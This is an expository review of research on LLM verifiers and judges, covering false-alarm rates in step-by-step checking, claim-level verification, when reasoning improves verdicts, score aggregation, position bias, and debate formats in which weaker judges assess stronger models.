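Suppose a check wrongly faults a sound step with probability a, and the verifier rejects a solution if any step fails. If the alarms are independent, a sound solution with n steps gets rejected with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If errors are independent and one flagged step is enough to reject a solution, a verifier that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps rejects 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of sound ten-step solutions. To reject only 5% of them, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. GPT-4's results on word sorting correspond to a rate of roughly 1.6% per step with direct questions and 4.4% with reasoning.

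Repeating each check can help or hurt, depending on how we combine the verdicts. With three independent checks per step and a 5% false alarm rate for each check, the results are:

| Rule for failing a step | False alarms per step | Sound 10-step solutions rejected | Sound 20-step solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single check fails it | 5% | 40% | 64% |
| At least two of three checks fail it | 0.7% | 7% | 14% |
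| Any of three checks fails it | 14% | 79% | 95% |

In practice, repeated checks of the same text are far from independent. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a verifier for university-level proofs and tested it on 94 of them. A single pass accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs. If the errors were independent, requiring all eight passes to accept a proof would reduce this to 0.814⁸, or 19%. The actual figure was 79.4%, so the passes mostly rejected the same valid proofs. The requirement also raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, which is worth the small loss of valid proofs for a verifier that mainly errs by accepting too much. Checks of different steps may be less correlated than repeated checks of one proof, so false alarms could still build up over a long solution.

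A false alarm can also come from a real but harmless flaw. In an example from *LemmaBench* (2026), GPT-5 passed six of the seven parts of a proof and failed the other because it contained an unjustified clause, which the proof never used. GPT-5 acknowledged in its explanation that the main argument was correct but still rejected the proof, while Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted it.

One remedy is to ask the verifier whether the conclusion depends on the flawed step. Kong and colleagues had their expert annotators separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from errors that a small correction would fix. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad solutions by leading models, is stricter and labels every step that follows from a mistake as wrong. A verifier prompted to apply one standard will score badly on labels that follow the other.

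### Splitting a solution into smaller checks

Several newer methods keep the step-by-step structure but make each check easier. Researchers often test them on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to maths problems of grade-school to olympiad level. The verifier has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of error-free solutions that the verifier passes and the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error. This differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall.

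Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NCV*, an unrelated group to the one behind *Generative Verifiers*, check a solution claim by claim:

1. Split each step into its separate claims, or "nodes". Many steps contain only one.
2. Show the verifier the problem, the claims it has already accepted and the next claim, and ask whether that claim is correct.
3. Repeat the question three times, with a short output limit, and take the majority verdict. A stricter version fails the claim after any negative verdict.
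4. Stop at the first failed claim and report its step. If every claim passes, accept the solution.

With the open model Qwen2.5-32B, the average results on ProcessBench were:

| Method | F1 | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| One reasoned check of the whole solution | 45.2 | 177 |
| Vote over eight reasoned checks | 49.3 | 1,619 |
| One short check per claim | 54.9 | – |
| Three short checks per claim | 61.4 | 28 |
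| Reasoned checks per claim | 69.0 | – |

The last row is uncertain because the paper attributes the score of 69.0 to short checks in its main results but to reasoned checks in its comparison of components. The token counts also leave out the input. Checking ten claims three times each means processing the problem 30 times unless the software caches the shared text.

Claim-by-claim checks find more errors than the eight-way vote but also reject more sound solutions. On the olympiad problems in the main results, Qwen2.5-32B located 55.8% of first errors with claim checks, compared with 25.3% with the vote. The share of sound solutions it passed fell from 95.9% to 69.3%, and F1 rose from 40.0 to 61.9. But if 90% of the solutions were sound, the vote would be right on 89% of them and claim checks on only 68%. The benefit of claim checks also depends on the model. With Llama 3.3 70B, they had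 the same average F1 as the vote, 58.0.

How much of a solution to check at once and how much earlier text to show the verifier are separate choices. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues) tested both. In its first task, a program adds neighbouring numbers in a row to make a shorter row, and repeats this until one number remains. Half of the solutions contained one wrong digit. With eight starting numbers there are 28 additions to check, and Qwen2.5-72B scored an F1 of 49.5 when it checked them all in one call. It scored 98.1 when each call contained one addition and its two inputs. The single-call prompt also told the model to examine every equation, and its written check appeared to do so. Telling a model to go step by step therefore does not replace separate calls.

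Ordinary written solutions are harder to divide into tiny pieces, so on ProcessBench Fang and colleagues checked one paragraph at a time and showed the verifier all the paragraphs it had already accepted. With Qwen2.5-32B on competition problems, checking by paragraph instead of checking the whole solution at once raised F1 from 49.4 to 72.7. Another method, PARC, first has a model pick out the few earlier statements that each step needs. It scored 66.5, perhaps because the model sometimes leaves out a statement the verifier needs.

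Checking a solution in smaller pieces can reduce false rejections. The small Qwen2.5-7B accepted 66.3% of error-free solutions to grade-school problems when it checked them whole and 89.1% when it checked them one paragraph at a time. A weak model may fail to follow a long solution and report errors that aren't there.

Sun asks the verifier not only to judge each step of a proof but also to write a fuller version of it that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. The verifier may use earlier statements in the proof, routine logic, and outside theorems for which it gives a proof or a precise source. A step stays open until the model completes this expansion. To fail a step, the model must identify a specific flaw, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and confirm it in a second look. The system rejects the proof after five rounds without progress.

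Sun compared this method with simpler prompts on 21 research-level proofs, of which 11 were valid. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs wrongly rejected | Invalid proofs wrongly accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.67 of 11 | 2.33 of 10 | 16 of 21 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 2 of 11 | 1 of 10 | 18 of 21 |
| Codex 5.4, expanding each step | 3 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 18 of 21 |

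Expanding each step gave the same number of correct verdicts as plain sentence-by-sentence checks. It produced one fewer false acceptance and one more false rejection, which suits a user who must avoid accepting a bad proof. All three false rejections from expanding steps involved conventions that specialists leave unstated. In a side test, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to find any flaws or significant gaps. Sun suspects the model had already seen material about these public problems. Also, 21 proofs are too few to establish which method is best.

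### How well current models find errors

Newer models find many more errors in solutions to simple problems, but some also reject more sound solutions. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B checked whole solutions to ProcessBench's grade-school problems and passed 98.5% of the sound ones, but found the first error in only 45.9% of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 found the first error in 80.7% of the faulty solutions but passed only 79.3% of the sound ones.

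Short formal proofs have become easy for leading LLMs to check. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 told correct equational proofs from broken ones 98% of the time, where guessing scores 50%. On the test's next level, three other leading models scored 15 to 25 points lower than they did on the first.

Long proofs in ordinary mathematical prose remain hard. Kong and colleagues had eleven models check 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and compared the results with expert annotations. Another model then judged whether each verifier's explanation agreed with the experts' explanation, and people confirmed 96.7% of those judgements. Four of the results were:

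| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 18% of the invalid proofs for a wrong or incomplete reason. A test that scores only the verdict would count those rejections as correct, but a solver that acted on the explanation might try to fix the wrong step. When GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs, it was nearly always too strict, often about a conventional omission or a choice of notation. Most of the invalid proofs it accepted contained a faulty inference or an incomplete argument.

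The researchers deliberately kept proofs on which repeated checks disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher than on typical proofs. The models also date from mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

On 31 problems for which Kong and colleagues had results for both writing and checking proofs, models that wrote better proofs were much better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). Their combined score for valid and invalid proofs was hardly any better (0.21), because some strong provers rejected too many valid proofs.

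Finding the mistake that ruined an agent's work is difficult too. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45.2% to 50.0% in repeated tests. The judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may explain some of the misses. Errors are also harder to find in more difficult tasks. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in finding the first error was 16.8% lower on GAIA, a set of demanding assistant tasks, than on multi-document questions.

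### Prompt wording and model size

Qi and colleagues measured how much the prompt's wording affects a reasoned check. They tested four prompts on two sizes of Google's Gemma model, using 60 maths problems and 60 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver works out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the true answers, supplied the labels. The table shows average accuracy for a single check.

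| Prompt | 4B model, maths | 4B model, puzzles | 27B model, maths | 27B model, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the task | 85.0% | 53.3% | 91.7% | 68.3% |
| Generic 1 | 88.9% | 57.8% | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| Generic 2 | 86.7% | 58.3% | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| Generic 3 | 80.6% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 72.8% |

One problem is worth 1.7 points, so most of the differences between prompts amount to a few problems. The exception is the larger model on puzzles, where the best and worst prompts are 13 problems apart. The worst was the prompt written for the puzzles, which told the verifier to look for missed cases and unsupported conclusions as well as wrong answers. Its precision of 84.7% and its accuracy together show that most of its errors were rejections of correct solutions. The verifier was probably rejecting solutions that reached the right answer through an incomplete argument.

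The larger model did better with every prompt, by 5 to 9 points on maths and 13 to 32 on puzzles. But each model in the study normally checks its own solutions, so the two models may have judged different solutions. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong puzzle solutions, the 4B model accepted only 26 of the 50 right ones, even with 16 checks of each combined.

Taking the majority verdict from three checks changed accuracy by less than two points in every case. For these models, a better prompt or a larger model improved accuracy more than repeating the same check.

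## When reasoning improves a verdict and when it does not

The clearest way to measure what reasoning adds is to run the same judge model on the same candidates twice, once with reasoning and once without. In studies that do this, reasoning helps most when the judge has to work out which answer is right. It helps less, and sometimes makes verdicts worse, when the judge is applying a policy, recalling a fact, or giving a score after a brief explanation.

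### One model with reasoning on and off

Subramanian tested GPT-5.6 with reasoning off and at medium effort, and Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, with reasoning off and on. In every case, the visible reply was only a verdict.

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
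| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |

For GPT-5.6, reasoning added 8.7 points on JudgeBench, where the judge often has to solve a problem, but only 1.8 on LLMBar, where it has to identify which reply follows an instruction. On a set of 300 replies that people had rated for helpfulness, the rank correlation between GPT-5.6's scores and the human ratings was 0.43 both with and without reasoning.

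Reasoning improved Qwen3.5-4B's scores by 12.7 to 18.4 points on all three benchmarks, so a weak judge may need reasoning for comparisons that a strong judge can make without it. On JudgeBench, the small model with reasoning did about as well as GPT-5.6 without it.

Subramanian limited the small model to 4,000 tokens per verdict. If it was still reasoning when it reached the limit, the software cut the reasoning off and forced an answer. This happened for 63% of verdicts on JudgeBench, 42% on RewardBench 2 and 26% on LLMBar. On LLMBar, 70.9% of the forced verdicts were right, compared with 89.6% of the others. A higher limit might have helped, but the unfinished cases were probably also the hardest.

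The runs with reasoning also used only one answer order, while the figures without reasoning combine both. This probably makes the gain from reasoning look smaller than it is, because combining both orders raised the accuracy of Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, by 5.5 points on JudgeBench.

Qwen3.5-4B, running on a laptop GPU that was also doing other jobs, took a median of 117 seconds per verdict and generated 3,319 reasoning tokens. GPT-5.6 with reasoning replied over the network in a median of 2.7 seconds, so much of Qwen's delay probably comes from the hardware.

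### Reasoning compared with other kinds of help

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to help a judge that doesn't reason. They showed Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters each pair of RewardBench replies in both orders. The table gives results for the 4B model. The last column shows compute relative to the plain prompt on the reasoning category, which covers maths and code.

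| Setup | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0× |
| Three verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0× |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.7× |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.6× |
| Reasoning mode | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 2.5× |

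Reasoning mode raised accuracy on maths and code by 19 points. Combining three direct verdicts used more compute and gained less than one point, so the improvement doesn't come from extra compute alone.

On safety, the rubric beat reasoning by 7.6 points. The rubric described a correct refusal and penalised both harmful help and refusals of harmless requests. Reasoning cannot recover a policy that the prompt doesn't state, though a model may guess parts of it. The rubric also won with the 1.7B model (84.5% against 71.7%). The 0.6B model scored 44.0% with the rubric and 48.1% with reasoning, although Jayarao and colleagues describe the rubric's advantage as consistent across sizes. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the 0.6B model was too weak for the task with either method.

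The compute figures count arithmetic operations, which makes reasoning look faster than it is. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate its reasoning one token at a time. A verdict that needs 2.5 times the compute can therefore take much more than 2.5 times as long.

### Which judgements benefit

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Generative Verifiers* and *NCV*, later tested whether the same pattern holds on other benchmarks. It ran Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with and without reasoning, on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The extra tokens brought the largest gains on maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

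Reasoning matters only when it changes the verdict. Zhang and colleagues use the cases where verdicts with and without reasoning disagree to train a system that decides when to turn reasoning on. They found less to gain from picking the better mode as models grew, because larger models already judged more pairs correctly without reasoning. GPT-5.6's small gain on LLMBar fits this finding.

Reading through individual cases, the researchers noticed three patterns:

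- Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, such as an intermediate step or the consistency of a solution.
- It is redundant when the better answer is obvious on the surface, as it often is with factual recall and short questions.
- It hurts when the model widens the question and starts weighing considerations that don't matter.

These patterns come from selected examples, which don't show how often each pattern occurs. The patterns do fit the results by category. Checking a proof or a program means following steps that the model can write down. Writing more usually won't supply a fact the judge lacks. A safety judge without a rubric has to choose its own criteria and can easily include irrelevant ones.

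### When a brief explanation makes scores worse

Wang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about reasoning. They tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Prometheus 2, a model trained for evaluation. The material was RewardBench, plus 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which all the human judges had agreed. The judge did one of three things:

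- It scored one reply at a time from 1 to 9.
- It scored both replies in a single prompt.
- It chose the better reply.

Each prompt had two versions, one asking for the verdict immediately and one asking for a brief explanation first. The researchers read each verdict both as the mode (the most likely verdict) and as the mean (the expected score).

#### The mean and the mode

The mean score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, covering four models, three kinds of prompt, five test sets, and prompts with and without an explanation. When single replies are scored, nearly all of the mean's advantage seems to come from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right reply in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 0.037,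 or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

A finer scale didn't eliminate ties between the most likely scores, perhaps because the models used only a few of the available numbers. With 99 levels instead of nine, ties rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o and fell from 35% to 24% for Llama. Rounding the mean to a whole score on the nine-point scale removed most of the benefit of using the mean, lowering accuracy from 88.0% to 85.2% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 75.0% for Llama.

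Wang and colleagues also tried methods that penalise risk. One subtracts from the mean a measure of how far the score might fall below it, called the lower semi-deviation:

adjusted score = mean − √(average of max(mean − score, 0)²)

Suppose one reply is certain to score 7, while another has a 90% chance of 8 and a 10% chance of 1. The second has the higher mean (7.3), but its adjusted score is only 5.3, so the first reply ranks higher. This makes sense for checking correctness, where a small chance of a very low score may mean the judge has partly detected an error. On RewardBench, however, the adjustment raised accuracy only slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

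#### Explanations and accuracy

The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench using the mean. Each cell shows accuracy with a brief explanation, then without one.

| Judge | Scores one reply | Scores both replies | Chooses the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4%, 88.0% | 87.1%, 87.6% | 88.6%, 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7%, 79.3% | 72.1%, 76.8% | 74.2%, 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8%, 72.1% | 68.1%, 71.0% | 63.9%, 59.1% |
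| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6%, 75.2% | 70.5%, 70.8% | 69.7%, 48.8% |

When the judges gave scores, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. The effect was small for GPT-4o and much larger for the other three models. When the judges chose between replies, those three did better with an explanation, but their best results overall came from scoring one reply at a time without explaining.

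#### How one explanation narrows the distribution

A model could write many different explanations of the same candidate, and some would lead to a higher score than others. If x is the problem and candidate, v an explanation and s the score, the full distribution for a judge that explains first is

p(s | x) = Σ p(v | x) × p(s | x, v)

where the sum covers all possible explanations. Once the model has written one, we can read only p(s | x, v) for that explanation. If 60% of a verifier's possible checks would accept a solution, the full distribution gives "Yes" a probability of about 0.60, which correctly signals doubt, but any single check looks nearly certain.

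In terms of variance, the total spread is

Var(s) = average of Var(s | v) + variance of the mean score across explanations

and a single explanation hides the second part. Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing for GPT-4o and Llama and found it with every kind of prompt. When GPT-4o scored single RewardBench replies, the standard deviation of its score fell from about 0.8 points without an explanation to 0.3 with one.

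A narrow score distribution is fine if the explanation has found a real error, but it is a problem if the explanation is wrong or pushes two unequal replies to the same score. Leaving out the explanation raised accuracy for single replies by an average of 6.5 points when the score was the mean of the distribution, but only 1.4 points when it was the mode. So most of the information lost by including the explanation was about slight preferences, which a system that reads only the printed score doesn't use.

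When the four models scored single replies, the mean still beat the mode by an average of 2.3 points after an explanation, compared with 7.4 points without one. This supports the use of expected scores in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, where the model reasons first, but suggests that the benefit is usually larger without reasoning.

Wang and colleagues always used a single explanation, produced by picking the most likely token at each step, whereas *Generative Verifiers* and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* average over several sampled explanations. Averaging restores the part of the spread that a single explanation misses, so a judge that samples many explanations might lose less accuracy, or none.

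A coarse scale can also hide a newer reasoning judge's slight preferences. Subramanian had Claude Opus 5.5 reason about 16 responses to each PPE problem and score each one. Its top-scoring response was right 67.3% of the time on a scale from 1 to 6 and about 91% of the time on a scale from 1 to 100. On the coarse scale, 10 to 15 of the 16 responses typically tied for the top score. A finer scale helped here, though it had done little for GPT-4o. When a reasoning judge does poorly, counting ties can help show whether the scale is the cause rather than the reasoning.

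### Why the studies seem to disagree

Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning raised a 4B model's accuracy on RewardBench's maths and code by 19 points. In the same category, Wang and colleagues found that scores were more accurate without an explanation in all eight comparisons, by up to 16 points. At least three differences between the studies might explain the conflicting results.

The effect of reasoning may depend on whether the labels record correctness or human preference. Reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.6's agreement with human helpfulness ratings, so the type of label probably explains some of the variation between benchmarks. But it can't explain the two studies' conflicting results on maths and code, because both used the same labels there.

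The type of verdict explains more. Jayarao and colleagues and *Reasoning Is Not Free* both had the judge choose between two replies. When the three small models tested by Wang and colleagues did the same, an explanation improved their accuracy on maths and code by 13 to 26 points. The evidence on small models therefore agrees when we compare the same type of verdict. A model that names the better reply immediately must judge both replies and compare them before it produces any tokens, which seems difficult for small models. A model that writes a score for each reply already makes the comparison in steps.

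The type of verdict can't be the whole explanation either, because reasoning also made GPT-5.6 much better at scoring single responses to PPE problems. Its reasoning was very different from the kind Wang and colleagues tested. They asked models from 2023 and 2024 for a few sentences, while GPT-5.6 and the Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that developers usually train on problems with checkable answers. A few sentences may commit a model to a judgment without leaving room to redo a calculation or find a mistake.

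Newer models both reason for longer and are better at it, so the effects of training and length are hard to separate. For a current model with a reasoning mode, the studies by Subramanian and by Jayarao and colleagues are the better guide. The results from Wang and colleagues apply most directly to an older or smaller model that is only prompted to explain itself. With such a model, a direct score, taken as a mean, is worth testing before adding explanations.

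### Problem difficulty and the source of the answer

Zhou and colleagues studied what makes verifiers more likely to err, using 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often 15 models solved it in 64 attempts each. All the verifiers wrote an explanation before their verdict, so the main results show when reasoned verdicts are wrong but don't measure how much the reasoning helps.

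As problems became easier, verifiers accepted more of the right answers, but their success in rejecting wrong ones showed no consistent trend. Case studies suggest that verifiers reject right answers to hard problems because they often solve the problem themselves and compare results. Their own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, and they then reject a correct candidate because it differs from theirs.

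The generator's strength mainly affected verdicts on wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems where each had made at least one error, so that difficulty would not distort the comparison. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the small Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to notice. A strong generator may miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so a verifier that checks for contradictions finds none.

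A stronger verifier helped least on hard problems. On maths problems that the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, however good the verifier was at solving problems.

These effects matter when a verifier filters a generator's answers. Before filtering, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B on fairly easy maths problems. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead was only 2.5 points, because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch. Replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B made little difference on very easy problems, very hard problems, or answers from a strong generator, but filtering with either verifier also helped least in these cases.

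Zhou and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning than the brief checks in the main tests. In this mode, the models were better at rejecting wrong answers on easier problems, a trend the brief checks hadn't shown. Errors from strong generators remained harder to catch. Together with the gains on maths and code, this suggests that long reasoning helps most on problems that take several steps but are still within the verifier's ability.

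### Consistency with and without an explanation

Reasoning can also make verdicts more stable. When Jayarao and colleagues reversed the order of the replies, Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. When another model had padded the worse reply with extra words, consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Reasoning also helped on average when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one reply or included an irrelevant remark about one of the assistants. The exceptions were small. On difficult chat questions, for example, naming the supposed source of a reply, such as ChatGPT or a human expert, changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without.

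Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges, both with and without asking them to write an explanation before the verdict. The judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, and those in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often seven of the judges gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of two answers was reversed.

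| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, direct | Hard, explained | Hard, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |

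Without an explanation, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges depend on explanations while the strongest can do without them. The results fit this conclusion only loosely, because on the hard set GPT-4o-mini became more consistent without explanations, and Qwen3-4B barely changed while the larger Qwen3-30B became much less consistent.

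Two features of the test make the results for strong judges harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have used hidden reasoning even when told not to explain, so its stability is weak evidence that a strong judge doesn't need to reason. The judges could also declare ties, and a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless. DeepSeek-V3 may therefore have become more consistent either by judging better or by declaring more ties.

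Reasoning didn't stop fake citations from swaying judges. In Subramanian's tests, adding one to the wrong answer changed about 30% of verdicts for every generative judge, including Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Judges may treat a citation as evidence even though they can't check it, and reasoning can't reveal whether a book or web page exists.

Fixing the criteria in advance can also help. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question, so they had each judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%. It also reduced by 11.0% the number of verdicts that would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a coherent ranking, with no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

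## Showing a judge a critic or opposing advocates

A judge working alone can reason at length without testing the one input or step that would expose an error. Another model can point out that input or step, but it can also mislead the judge. In the best controlled study so far, a critic substantially improved verdicts when it was a better verifier than the judge and made almost no difference otherwise.

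### Who argues and what the judge reads

| Format | Who argues | Who picks the side | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | Nobody | – | The problem and the candidate |
| Consultancy | One model, the consultant | The consultant or the experimenter | The candidate and a defence of it |
| Single critique | A critic | The critic, who may agree or disagree | The candidate and the critic's first statement |
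| Critic debate | The candidate's author and a critic | The critic | The candidate and several speeches from both |
| Assigned debate | Two advocates | The experimenter | Arguments for two opposite answers |

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran the first four formats. Their critic debate has four steps:

1. A model called the proposer solves the problem. Its solution is the candidate.
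2. The critic reads the problem and the candidate, and states whether it agrees.
3. The proposer and the critic each write a speech without seeing the other's. They read both speeches and write a second one.
4. The judge reads everything and decides whether the candidate is correct.

In an assigned debate, one advocate usually has to defend a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) prompts each debater to argue its claim until the end. The judge decides when to stop and then gives each answer a probability. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a second version of the debate in which debaters A and B swap answers, to balance out any effect of order.

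A fair test of debate needs two controls: the judge alone, and consultancy, where the judge reads a one-sided defence of the candidate. Comparing debate with the judge alone shows whether the arguments help at all. Comparing it with consultancy shows whether the critic adds anything beyond more text and a clearer explanation of the candidate. If consultancy is the only control, debate can look useful just because the one-sided defence made the judge worse. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, one judge had a macro-F1 of 0.792 alone, 0.777 after consultancy and 0.787 after debate. These differences are too small to mean much, but they illustrate the problem, because the judge did better after debate than after consultancy but best alone.

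A fair test of debate against consultancy also needs a fair version of consultancy. In some older experiments, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it produced.

### Five pairs of models

The study used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is right if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge always saw the full problem and the candidate solution, so the critic had no private evidence. The proposer and critic were copies of one model, which solved more of the problems than the judge did. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

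The table's two "alone" columns show macro-F1 for the critic's first statement and for the unaided judge, calculated from the paper's error counts. The last column shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points, with a 95% interval.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Critic alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
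| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.90 | 0.74 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.74 | 0.62 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. In the last two, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 3 and 5 points or more, respectively, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

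The next table shows false acceptances, then false rejections, as percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0, 4.7 | 16.0, 3.5 | 7.9, 3.4 | 8.7, 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3, 10.8 | 18.3, 0.8 | 9.2, 0.0 | 8.3, 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0, 21.0 | 27.7, 2.5 | 19.2, 0.8 | 18.5, 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0, 3.7 | 13.5, 4.6 | 14.9, 3.2 | 13.5, 3.4 |
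| Qwen3-4B | 11.3, 13.8 | 13.3, 10.3 | 11.1, 11.4 | 14.9, 7.5 |

The first three judges did better with debate than with consultancy, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong candidates. Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. When verdicts serve as rewards, accepting a wrong candidate does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

The effect of debate looks different for Opus 4.5, which rejected about a third of the right answers when judging alone. Debate removed nearly all of those false rejections, but Opus 4.5 accepted slightly more wrong answers than it had alone.

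### What the successful pairings had in common

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The first is that the critic classifies candidates better than the unaided judge. It isn't enough for the stronger model to be better at checking answers than at solving problems, since that was true in all five pairings and debate still failed in two. In those two, the critic classified candidates little or no better than the judge. The paper describes the gap for gpt-oss as slightly negative, but by its error counts the critic was about 6 points below the judge.

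The second condition is that the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarizing it. Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and labeled whether each contained an independent check, such as tracing the program on an input. With a critic present, 91% to 100% of the three successful judges' sampled verdicts contained one. The rate for gpt-oss-20B was 82% after consultancy and 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B it was 67% and 53%.

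No person checked these labels. The two conditions also held or failed together in all five pairings, so we can't tell from them which condition matters more. The gpt-oss judge may also have had little to check. In the one gpt-oss transcript the paper prints, the critic's first statement gives its decision to disagree but no reasons.

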